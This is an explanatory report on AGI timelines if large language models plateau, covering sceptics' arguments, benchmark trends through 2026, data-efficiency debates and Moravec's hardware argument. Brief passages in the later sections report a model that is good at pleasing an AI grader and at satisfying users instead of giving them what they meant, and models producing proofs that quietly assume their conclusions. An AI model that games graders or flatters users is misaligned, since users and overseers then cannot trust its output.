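# AGI timelines if large language models plateau, and the case for the 2030s from cheap brain-scale experiments

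## What it means for language models to plateau

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Many forecasts of its arrival assume that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, will keep improving until they get there. Many AI researchers doubt this. If they are right, the date depends on new ideas, or on existing ones that nobody has made work yet.

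One argument puts AGI in the 2030s even if LLMs plateau. According to this argument, a training run that uses about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning is now cheap, so far more people can afford to look for the missing ideas than could a decade ago. Most of this report is about the numbers behind that claim, but people use "plateau" to mean at least three different things.

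### Some vocabulary

Definitions of AGI differ, and the choice of definition alone can shift a forecast by years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, uses a demanding one. His test case, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Transformative AI (TAI) is a related term for AI of any design that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. An AI that ran most of the world's laboratories and factories would count as transformative even if it could not write a decent novel.

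An LLM is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters so that the network first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Later training uses, for instance, maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The term "LLM" now also covers systems with this later training, tools such as web search, and the ability to handle other kinds of data, such as images.

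Engineers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 1.5 × 2.25. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 50 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²³ FLOP,

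which forecasters usually write as 6e23. Hardware has a speed, in FLOP per second, and it is easy to confuse the two. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need 19 years for this run. A thousand such chips would need a week at full speed, or more like two or three weeks at the speeds engineers get in practice. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a run of 6e25 FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than this one.

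Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that they reach the same performance with less computation. If an old method needs 1e24 FLOP to reach some exam score and a new one needs 1e23, better algorithms have reduced the computation needed by one order of magnitude. The performance that a given amount of computation produces depends on the network's design. Byrnes points to a 2020 paper on scaling laws in which LSTMs, an older kind of network, and transformers, the kind used in today's LLMs, improved at predicting text along different curves.

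A paradigm is a basic way of building AI, and a new one changes the learning algorithm rather than the size of the system. Chess is a small example. For decades the strongest programs searched through millions of positions and scored them with hand-written rules. In 2017 AlphaZero, which had trained its neural network by playing against itself, beat Stockfish 8, a champion program built the older way.

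### Byrnes's FAQ on "LLM plateau-ism"

A few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Byrnes (2023) set out the sceptical position in a list of questions and answers titled *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He takes it as obvious that transformative AI (TAI) will come eventually, since people could in principle run brain-like algorithms on computer chips, many times faster than a brain and in enormous numbers. He asks what sort of algorithm will get there first, and sorts the possibilities into six categories, A to F.

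Categories A and B are LLMs. C is a broad class of systems closely related to LLMs. D covers deep learning more generally, meaning neural networks with many layers. E extends beyond deep learning to designs more like the brain. The brain has neural networks, but Byrnes doesn't consider them "deep". He gives F, the last category, negligible weight. *Summaries of top forum posts 24th 30th April 2023* (2023), a weekly digest of online posts, reduces the list to an LLM, something similar to or involving LLMs, and a quite different algorithm.

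Byrnes defines an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who thinks that A and B, and usually C as well, will plateau before they reach TAI, and he counts himself as one. He puts low weight on A, B and C, though he is more nervous about C because it includes many designs he has never thought of. E is his favourite, and he suspects that he is the only full-time researcher on existential risk from AI who would say so.

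The FAQ is not evidence that LLMs will plateau, because Byrnes declines to argue the point. He reasons that if his ideas about what LLMs lack are wrong, the world loses little when he keeps them to himself, and if they are right, publishing them could bring dangerous AI sooner. Readers therefore get his conclusion but only bits of his reasoning. In the comments, for example, he writes that reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, is central to how brains learn, whereas in the LLMs of the time it was a finishing step. Developers have since made it a much larger part of LLM training, which might have changed his mind but has not. In *Foom & Doom 1* he extends his prediction to LLMs with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with images and other data, and with "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep notes. He still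 offers no argument for the prediction there, but it is bolder than the 2023 version and easier to prove wrong.

Other sceptics define the limits of language models differently. A commenter on the FAQ distinguished three positions: that scaling up today's transformer will never be enough to produce AGI; that a transformer will not become AGI by learning to predict text, but might with other data or objectives; and that a language model could become AGI, but only with a different architecture or training method. The first claim is much weaker than Byrnes's. Someone who holds it may still expect an existing laboratory to build AGI after modest changes to its methods, and so would be a plateau-ist only in a limited sense.

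### Three claims under one word

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note at the top of the FAQ saying that he stands by the substance but regrets the word "plateau". He writes that in 2023 he should have described the view that LLMs may or may not keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others, and that the others matter enough to keep LLMs from ever becoming transformative. His example is chess engines, which nobody expects to transform the world even though they keep improving with no sign of levelling off. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, from 2024, which easily beats Stockfish 16, from 2023. One could call this a plateau in the sense that a chess engine would get stuck at 50% on a test made half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, but he still thinks the word was a poor choice.

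In its simplest sense, "plateau" means a **stall**, where larger models and longer training no longer raise scores. But scores also stop rising once models answer nearly every question correctly, so anyone who sees a flat curve should first check whether the test can still measure improvement.

In a **slowdown**, the method would still improve with more inputs, but data, money or chips run short. Byrnes attributes this view to "empirical" plateau-ists, who are not very impressed by current LLMs and grant that later ones will be better, but calculate that the planet will run out of data or computing power before LLMs reach TAI. In a footnote, he offers a weaker wording that suits them, in which LLMs only have to slow down so much that some other kind of AI reaches TAI first, even if LLMs might have reached it eventually.

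The chess comparison describes a **missing ability**. Scores and products keep improving, but LLMs never gain something essential. Byrnes's "theoretical" plateau-ists believe this because they think LLMs are the wrong kind of machine for part of what TAI must do. *A Bear Case*, an online essay from early 2025, takes a similar view. It forecasts continued progress and avoids saying that the first, text-predicting stage of training will plateau, but it rates every known avenue of improvement as insufficient for AGI. For Byrnes, the telltale sign is that AI can't run a large project for years, such as the company in his definition of AGI. He wrote in 2025 that current AI can do pieces of the work, but people have to step in repeatedly to assign tasks and keep the whole project on track.

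Ordinary test scores are weak evidence about whether language models still lack an ability, because higher scores on tests that don't measure the ability can't show that models have gained it. But sceptics who can't name a test that would change their minds are not making a forecast. Their claim that an ability is missing is useful only if they say what the ability is and how to detect it.

### Forecasting on a condition

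Someone who is unsure whether LLMs will suffice needs two forecasts and a weight for each. A conditional forecast is a probability stated on an assumption, and the two combine like this, where T is some year:

P(AGI by T) = P(LLMs suffice) × P(AGI by T, given that LLMs suffice) + P(plateau) × P(AGI by T, given plateau)

With made-up weights of one half each, and made-up chances of 80% and 20% by some year, the total comes to 50%.

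The sum is valid only if every possible future falls on exactly one side, so that the two weights add up to one. A future in which LLMs slow down and another design overtakes them belongs under "plateau", even if LLMs would have reached AGI a decade later. An AGI that contains an LLM as one component among several would fall in Byrnes's category C, and one forecaster may count it as "LLMs suffice" while another counts it as "plateau". Those two forecasters could then give very different probabilities of a plateau even if they agree about everything that will happen.

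Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist known for his work on machine learning security, writes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that he would not be surprised if language models outperformed human experts at most or all economically useful mental work within three to five years. He also would not be surprised if, in five years, the models had improved only in "normal" ways, becoming cheaper and more capable without causing upheaval.

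People often overlook the probability they themselves give to TAI coming from something other than LLMs. Byrnes complained in 2023 that colleagues who said they were at least 50% confident that TAI would come from outside categories A to C still talked and planned as if it would certainly come from inside them. His charitable explanation is that the LLM scenario is more urgent and easier to work on. That is a fair reason for choosing a research project, but it doesn't justify leaving half of one's own probability out of a forecast.

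### Why the date stays open

The final factor in the formula is the chance of AGI by some year given a plateau. The FAQ argues that this chance need not be close to zero for the near future, because a plateau in LLMs doesn't mean that AGI is far off. AI looks wildly different from how it looked 10 or 20 years ago, and it will presumably look wildly different again in another 10 or 20. Byrnes considers that span more than enough for someone to invent a new technique and for others to refine it and scale it up. He thinks people who expect a plateau have no right to be confident that this won't happen, though he doesn't claim that it will. His own range in 2025, given with a shrug, was "probably 5–25 years".

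The human brain strengthens the case by showing that some algorithm can found companies and invent sciences. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes adds that the brain's design must be fairly simple, since it has to fit in the genome. But we can't infer much from this about how long it will take to find the algorithm, and Byrnes notes that decades of work and billions of dollars have so far failed to find the one the brain uses to learn. Good ideas can also arrive late for no obvious reason. In the comments on the FAQ, he asks why Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for updating many connected probabilities at once, in 1982 and not in 1962. A reader answers that it had little use before people had computers. Byrnes replies that the mainframes of the 1960s could have run it, and that Gauss had the basic idea of another algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, in 1805, although its modern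 form dates from 1965. If he is right, a useful idea can be feasible for decades before anyone develops it, which counts against both very early dates and confident late ones.

How long AGI would be delayed depends on the kind of plateau. A stall would probably reduce investment first, and it is unclear whether that would speed or slow the search for new ideas. Byrnes considers a similar case, a deliberate pause on larger LLMs. A pause would leave researchers with weaker LLM assistants and companies with less profit to reinvest in research, and perhaps some discoveries need very large training runs. But giant runs may be a distraction, and a frontier that stops moving becomes cheaper to reach, so more groups can compete on algorithms. On balance he expects a pause to speed up algorithmic progress, though he isn't very confident. A stall would be harsher than a pause in one way, because investors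 might take it as evidence against AI as a whole and stop funding alternatives to LLMs too.

If LLM progress slows, the effect on AGI timelines depends on which input is scarce. A shortage of text would hurt LLMs but have little effect on a design that learned from as little data as a child does. A shortage of chips or money would hold back every approach that needs a lot of computation. LLMs would also still be improving slowly, so they might reach AGI before another approach did.

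If LLMs only lack an ability, their makers will keep earning money and buying chips, so whoever finds the missing piece can immediately run it on a great deal of hardware. Researchers would also have steadily better LLMs to help them search, though how much these would help is disputed. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects LLMs to be useful in the way that Google or PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, is useful. A commenter on the FAQ expects an automated process to try millions of ideas and stumble on the right ones. Commercial success could also slow the search by giving laboratories less reason to look beyond LLMs. The timeline also depends on how much is missing. A component that can be added to an existing LLM might take a few years to find and deploy, while a new learning algorithm would have to start from toy demonstrations.

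## Whether current systems show a plateau

By December 2026, LLM scores on public tests had shown no sign of stalling. Evidence on whether LLMs are missing an ability is more mixed, because models that solve research-level mathematics still fall short at ordinary office work.

### Test scores

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), because models eventually score near the maximum on a single test. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model. A harder benchmark can extend the scale as long as some models have taken both it and the older ones. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, set at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, set at 150.

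*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5's score 13 months earlier. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, so Astra is on the trend or slightly ahead of it. Scores on a second index were still rising in November. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

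A temporary pause in progress can look like a plateau. GPT-4 held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) longer than any other model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and then progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after as in the two years before.

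The same data partly support the sceptics. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training have since improved by only 6 points a year, partly because laboratories moved their effort to reasoning. Still, someone who predicted a plateau in early 2024 would have been partly right about the training method used at the time. They would have been wrong about LLMs in general, because developers found another way to train them.

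Scores on two individual tests have risen much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in small, game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of these environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Six months later, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported 62.7% for Astra on its standard harness, the software that carries observations and actions between test and model. This is the fair comparison with the March score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes 99.9%, which Astra scored with another harness that used OpenAI's methods for managing context. The additional 37 points came from software around the model, mostly from how it handled memory.

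FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In OpenAI's results, which the software company Vellum reproduces, Astra scored 97.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%. Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026 and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the earliest and latest scores aren't strictly comparable. But even if errors had invalidated four in ten problems, they would explain little of the rise. Epoch AI now considers Tier 4 saturated, so flat scores on it in the future won't be evidence of a plateau.

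Time horizons have run into a similar limit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't give reliable values above that. It has too few very long tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on a handful of successes and on the curve METR fits through them. The published chart therefore can't show whether the horizon has kept doubling since then or levelled off.

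### Signs of a slowdown

A slowdown is harder to rule out than a stall, because the linear rise on the ECI has required exponentially growing amounts of computation. Some forecasters expect that growth to ease after 2030, which could slow the rise. According to Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next year in its November 2026 assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

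Data may run short in some fields and not others. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that scaling will continue until AI matches people at AI research, and that very fast progress inside data centres will follow. Expertise would come later in thousands of specialised fields, each of which has its own data to collect. On this account, a shortage of data would slow progress but not stop it. The argument relies on AI research being a skill that models can learn without much specialised data, which people who expect a plateau would dispute.

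### Work outside the tests

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its staff.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes a similar mismatch in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He thinks GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. One institute's tasks and one reviewer's impressions are thin evidence, but they fit the idea that training on checkable problems improves the checkable part of a job faster than the rest.

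### How much data a model needs

Sceptics most often say that models lack sample efficiency, the ability to learn a given skill from little data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that models have made little clear progress on this and have improved mainly because developers feed them more and better data.

He estimates that a person who hears and sees 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is the top of the range. At the low end, 10 trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the human figure.

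His second comparison is driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and Patel says that even with the 16 earlier years of life included, this is at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. The claim holds better for Tesla than for Waymo. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its software, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as much. Waymo's 200 million or so autonomous road miles come to only about 70 times as much, so its total depends on how one counts the billions of miles it has simulated.

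Patel's more telling evidence comes from the training that follows a model's general training. Each new skill still takes hundreds of human experts to write example solutions and marking schemes, and their jobs are narrow. One kind of specialist, for example, turns old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel also notes that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface, but not its training methods, so he infers that data are the main driver of progress. This inference is weaker, since methods also spread through published research and engineers who change jobs.

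LLMs can be profitable for common tasks even if they learn very wastefully, because a developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Patel expects them to struggle with jobs that involve unfamiliar problems every day, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

### Whether the comparison is fair

A common objection is that evolution has already trained the human brain. Patel replies that the genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters fill terabytes. Evolution could have passed on good rules and goals for learning, but the genome is too small to hold the trained network. A head start from evolution also would not explain why a model already trained on the internet still needs so many teachers to learn another programming language.

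Critics of such comparisons put more weight on what a person learns before the test begins. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise its objects. People then took over 20 minutes to finish it, up from under 2. Much of their apparent speed in the original game had come from already knowing what ladders, keys and spikes are for. An LLM also learns quickly when it has the right background, and can often use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading the documentation once.

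People also take in much more than words. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that a human eye sends the brain around 10 million bits a second. Over the first 12 years, with a small allowance for the second eye, this adds up to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. But people born blind or deaf are about as intelligent as everyone else, which is hard to square with this explanation. Most of the visual stream is also repetition.

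Brain size is another candidate, because larger models learn more from each token. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. He argues that size can't close the gap, using the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 in what people call the Chinchilla paper. The law predicts a model's loss, meaning its average error at predicting text, from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

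loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

If developers divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D as well as possible, the parameter term A/Nᵃ comes out b/a times as large as the data term B/Dᵇ. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term at all. Its data term could therefore grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the loss returned to its old value, which means that the model would need less data by a factor of

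(1 + b/a)^(1/b).

The paper's estimates, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, give a factor of about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10, still far short of the thousands or millions he is trying to explain.

The calculation is correct, but the result depends on the exponents. Patel's claim that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result is true only for constants close to the measured ones. If both exponents were 0.1, the factor would be about 1,000. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the exponents for one training recipe, designed to save computation rather than data. Loss is also an awkward measure for comparing models with people, since even small LLMs seem to predict the next token better than humans do.

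### Larger networks and less data

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposes a different recipe in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He asks why neural networks need enormous amounts of data for their initial training when they look about as efficient as people in many narrow comparisons, such as learning an unknown language from a single book. He rejects the usual explanations. Adding images hasn't changed the scaling laws much, training on robot data hasn't helped with other tasks, and children don't seem to choose their lessons especially well, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times.

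Gwern's own explanation uses the statistical trade-off between bias and variance. A learner with high bias makes the same mistakes whatever data it sees, while a learner with high variance changes its conclusions a lot from one sample to another. He suggests that LLMs keep variance low and brains keep bias low. To imitate a brain, developers would build a network with far more parameters than its data seem to justify, and train it on a small, varied and carefully filtered collection. They would adjust it by very large amounts at each step, which he hopes would "catapult" it out of solutions that rely on memorising and into one that generalises. The network would perform poorly until late in training and, rather like a person, remember little of what it had read.

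One pass of 200 million tokens through 100 trillion parameters takes 1.2e23 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, less than half the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Storing the network would be a bigger problem than the computation. Gwern suggests starting with several trillion parameters and looking for better results on arithmetic and on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. He calls the idea speculative and reports no such experiment. Other researchers object that networks can generalise well without being so oversized. If Gwern is right, LLMs lack the right training recipe, but their architecture could stay much the same.

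The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on up to 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, says the results moved him away from thinking that LLMs inherently need huge amounts of data. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), he writes that entrants roughly matched GPT-2 by changing the architecture and making more passes over the same text. GPT-2, from 2019, trained on far more text, so this is a real gain in data efficiency. But a 13-year-old who has encountered 100 million words can do a great deal that GPT-2 can't, such as follow an argument or learn a new card game. The results show that part of the gap in data efficiency between LLMs and people came from developers having no reason to save data, but not that the same methods work at the level of an educated adult.

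Systems that practise inside a learned model of their environment can save even more data. EfficientZero V2 builds a model of a video game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play per game, its typical score on 26 Atari games was above the human baseline. But it beat the human score in only 15 of the 26, and in *Private Eye*, which requires long exploration before any reward, it scored 100 points against about 70,000 for a human. Such methods often save data by doing more computation on each example, so closing the data gap could make training more expensive.

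### Learning after training

Continual learning means lasting learning from experience after the main training has ended. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can learn from its context window, the text it can process at one time, but it loses what it learned when that text is gone. A standard LLM therefore can't get better at a job over its first few months, as a new employee can.

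Developers partly make up for this with notes. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows. According to Vellum, this means a long session no longer loses the record of why the first fix failed. Notes work well for such facts, but skills are harder to write down, and a model that reads its own notes before every task has to rebuild the skill each time.

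Epoch AI built EBR-bench, which uses the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers*, to test whether models get better at a hard task by attempting it. The first results, in July 2026, suggested that they struggle to do so. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, whose large gain on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment while acting in it. The two benchmarks measure related but different abilities, since a player can learn how a game works in one session and still fail to improve over many.

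### The argument about new concepts

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another researcher who works on existential risk from AI, thinks that the missing ability is more fundamental than memory. In his July 2025 dialogue with Demski, he distinguishes copying an idea from arriving at it oneself, which he calls gaining it "originarily". A child, for example, mostly works out what a chair is on her own and later attaches the word to it. The idea only has to be new to the learner. Benson-Tilsen argues that LLMs don't learn in this way, and that their success on a growing list of tasks is therefore weak evidence that they are becoming general. He challenges people who extrapolate from that list to justify doing so.

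Demski gave about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029, though he admits that his timelines tend to follow whoever he has talked to most recently. He first argued that GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil, GPT-4 like an undergraduate and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student, so it would be odd for progress to stop right at the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that the training data come from humans, so a halt near the human level would be quite natural. Demski agreed that this defeats his argument as stated.

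He then rebuilt it around changes in training. A model that imitates text can at best match the kinds of text people write in large quantities. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on automatically checked answers raises it further for tasks whose answers can be checked this way. OpenAI made two such changes between November 2022 and September 2024, and Demski expects more. LLMs might eventually derive everything that follows from existing human knowledge, and perhaps also infer general patterns from it. He cites an experiment in which a model shown only the inputs and outputs of a hidden computer function could sometimes write out the function's code.

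Demski found LLMs excellent as an interactive textbook on category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but unreliable when his questions were slightly unusual. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, the model tended to assume the conclusion partway through, and with newer versions the error was only harder to spot. He suspected that training had pushed models too far toward pleasing users and that better training might fix this. His assessment is now the most dated part of the dialogue. OpenAI says that Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and the FrontierMath scores make it hard to argue that LLMs can handle only textbook questions.

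Benson-Tilsen's main point still stands, because a model can solve an open problem by combining concepts that mathematicians already have. Demski has a second defence that doesn't require refuting this point. At an earlier debate, an audience member compared fixing LLM weaknesses to whack-a-mole, since there would always be another unknown weakness. Demski replied that developers can fail as often as they like and try again. They also don't need to fix every weakness themselves if LLMs become good enough at AI research to take over the work.

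### The "Bear Case" after 21 months

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis predicted that each new GPT would be a smaller improvement than the last, with "meaningless benchmark jumps" up to and including GPT-6. The benchmark jumps were larger than this suggests, and gains on the ECI have not shrunk. But he was picturing models trained with 1,000 or 10,000 times the computation, and much of the improvement came from reasoning and reinforcement learning instead. Whether the jumps are meaningless depends on what the models can do outside the tests.

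He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 but allowed that it might take years. He added that if AI "solved" mathematics, the rest of his predictions might fail. In September 2026, models beat FrontierMath's Tier 4, which didn't exist when he wrote. Tier 4 is a set of 43 problems with checkable answers, a small part of mathematics, so AI hasn't clearly "solved" the field, but it is closer to doing so than he thought likely.

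Ruthenis's prediction about agents seems to have held up worst. He wrote that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex enough, and that LLMs had hardly improved at this since GPT-3.5. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 built a working operating system from an empty folder in eight days, coordinating more than 1,000 copies working on parts of the job. The system starts up on a laptop and has its own core, drivers and login screen. This is a company's account of one demonstration, and operating systems are a well-documented kind of program. Even if we discount the result heavily for these reasons, it is far beyond what Ruthenis expected.

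He also predicted that reinforcement learning would not carry over meaningfully from domains where answers are easy to check. Hong's results and the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra's judgement support this prediction, but Fable 5.2's robotics results count against it. The model scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says that its skill extends to robot tasks it never trained on. These results also bear on Patel's argument, since he used robotics as a leading example of inefficient learning.

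It is too early to judge Ruthenis's long-range predictions. He expects LLMs to be very useful tools in the 2030s, but not autonomous engineers ten times as productive as a person, and he expects AGI to come from another approach, probably in the 2030s. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "High" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, which already fits poorly with the word "tools". Overall, Ruthenis underestimated how far LLMs would get by the end of 2026, which should lower confidence in his diagnosis but does not refute it.

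### Telling a missing ability from a temporary weakness

Developers can remove almost any particular weakness by training on it, and on a chart this would look the same as a weakness that fades because models are improving generally. A better test would count how many examples or attempts each generation of models needs to reach a fixed human standard at skills nobody has trained them for, such as using an invented programming language or playing an unpublished board game. If the count falls steadily, sample efficiency is improving and the gap may close without a new paradigm. If it barely changes while the ECI keeps rising, that would support the sceptics' view that the weakness is lasting.

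To measure continual learning, testers could let a model practise for a week, clear its context, and test what it retains a month later, once with its notes and once without. If the model succeeds only with its notes, that would suggest that ordinary software can make up for weak continual learning, much as OpenAI's context management did on ARC-AGI-3. If models keep repeating beginners' mistakes even with good notes, the problem probably lies in how they learn.

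A test of Benson-Tilsen's claim would have to measure invention. Researchers could train a model only on material from before some date and see whether it comes up with useful concepts that people introduced later, without a prompt that reveals them. Eight days is also much shorter than the years it takes to build a company. To test long projects, researchers could count how often a person has to step in per month of work, in areas less well documented than operating systems.

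Outsiders can also track spending, though it is a cruder sign. Patel says the firms supplying expert examples earn billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions. AI companies would stop paying for these examples if their models could learn a new job from a handful. So if that spending fell while models kept acquiring new skills, it would be good evidence that the gap was closing.

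## The argument from cheap experiments at brain scale

If LLMs plateau, someone has to find whatever they lack, and the argument for the 2030s is about how fast that search can go. People have mostly made it in online discussions, a few sentences at a time. In full, it goes like this:

1. The human brain shows that some learning algorithm can do all the intellectual work people do.
2. People learn most of their abilities within a lifetime, so the computation one brain performs while growing up is a fair guide to what training such an algorithm takes.
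3. Training runs of that size are now cheap.
4. When many people can afford many such runs, they find new ideas faster.
5. Researchers will therefore probably find the missing ideas in the 2030s.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that the brain runs a suitable algorithm, but the claim about lifetime learning is less settled. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supported it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He argued, much as Patel does, that the genome is too small to specify the brain's connections, so learning must determine many of them. Evolution may still have done much of the necessary computation beforehand, in which case a lifetime's computation is too low an estimate.

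The price of a brain-scale run is the easiest part of the argument to check because chips have rental prices, but the calculated price is only as accurate as the estimate of how much computation a brain performs.

The claim that cheap runs speed up discovery is the weakest part of the argument. The best test is how much computation past discoveries needed, and some of that evidence is unfavourable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested key innovations in small experiments and could account for less than a factor of 10 out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements helped more at larger scale, so a good idea can look mediocre in a small run.

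Even if all of this holds, the date in the conclusion doesn't follow, because it also depends on how many ideas are missing and how often researchers find one. Base rates for past breakthroughs, models of the growth of computation and surveys of experts are all relevant here.

### Moravec's precedent

Moravec claimed that AI improves as fast as its researchers' hardware does, and used this to explain why the field had achieved so little by 1990. Over the previous thirty years computers in general had become a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs had stayed at about 1 MIPS, or one million instructions per second. The first AI laboratories had the largest computers of their day, but as funding tightened and more groups shared it, researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. 1 MIPS cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 a few years later, and $1,000, the price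 of a basic personal computer, by 1990. Nobody needed anything cheaper, so from then on researchers bought faster machines as hardware improved. Their programs had about 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, a doubling roughly every 11 months. In the same years computers began to recognise ordinary speech and robots drove across the country.

Chess is Moravec's closest equivalent to a control group, because chess programs never went through the freeze. Computer companies liked the publicity and kept lending chess programmers their best machines. The programs went from atrocious play in 1958 to beating Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Moravec attributes some of this improvement to a handful of good ideas that programmers found by trial and error, but most of it to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

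He also explained why the hardware had to be cheap as well as fast. By his estimate, the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of a human brain, but he argued that nobody would use a $20 million machine to develop one artificial person when millions of real people were available inexpensively. AI would have to wait for cheap hardware, which he expected in the 2020s. He put the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Over 30 years that is about 10²³ instructions, not far from the figure people use in the argument today. However, he was estimating the speed needed to run a mind, and he thought factories might train robots on supercomputers a thousand times more powerful than the robots themselves.

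Either a lack of computing power or a lack of ideas could explain the thirty-year freeze in progress. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Chess supports Moravec's view that computing power was the constraint, but in chess a fast search can make up for a poor understanding of the game, and this may not be true of founding a company.

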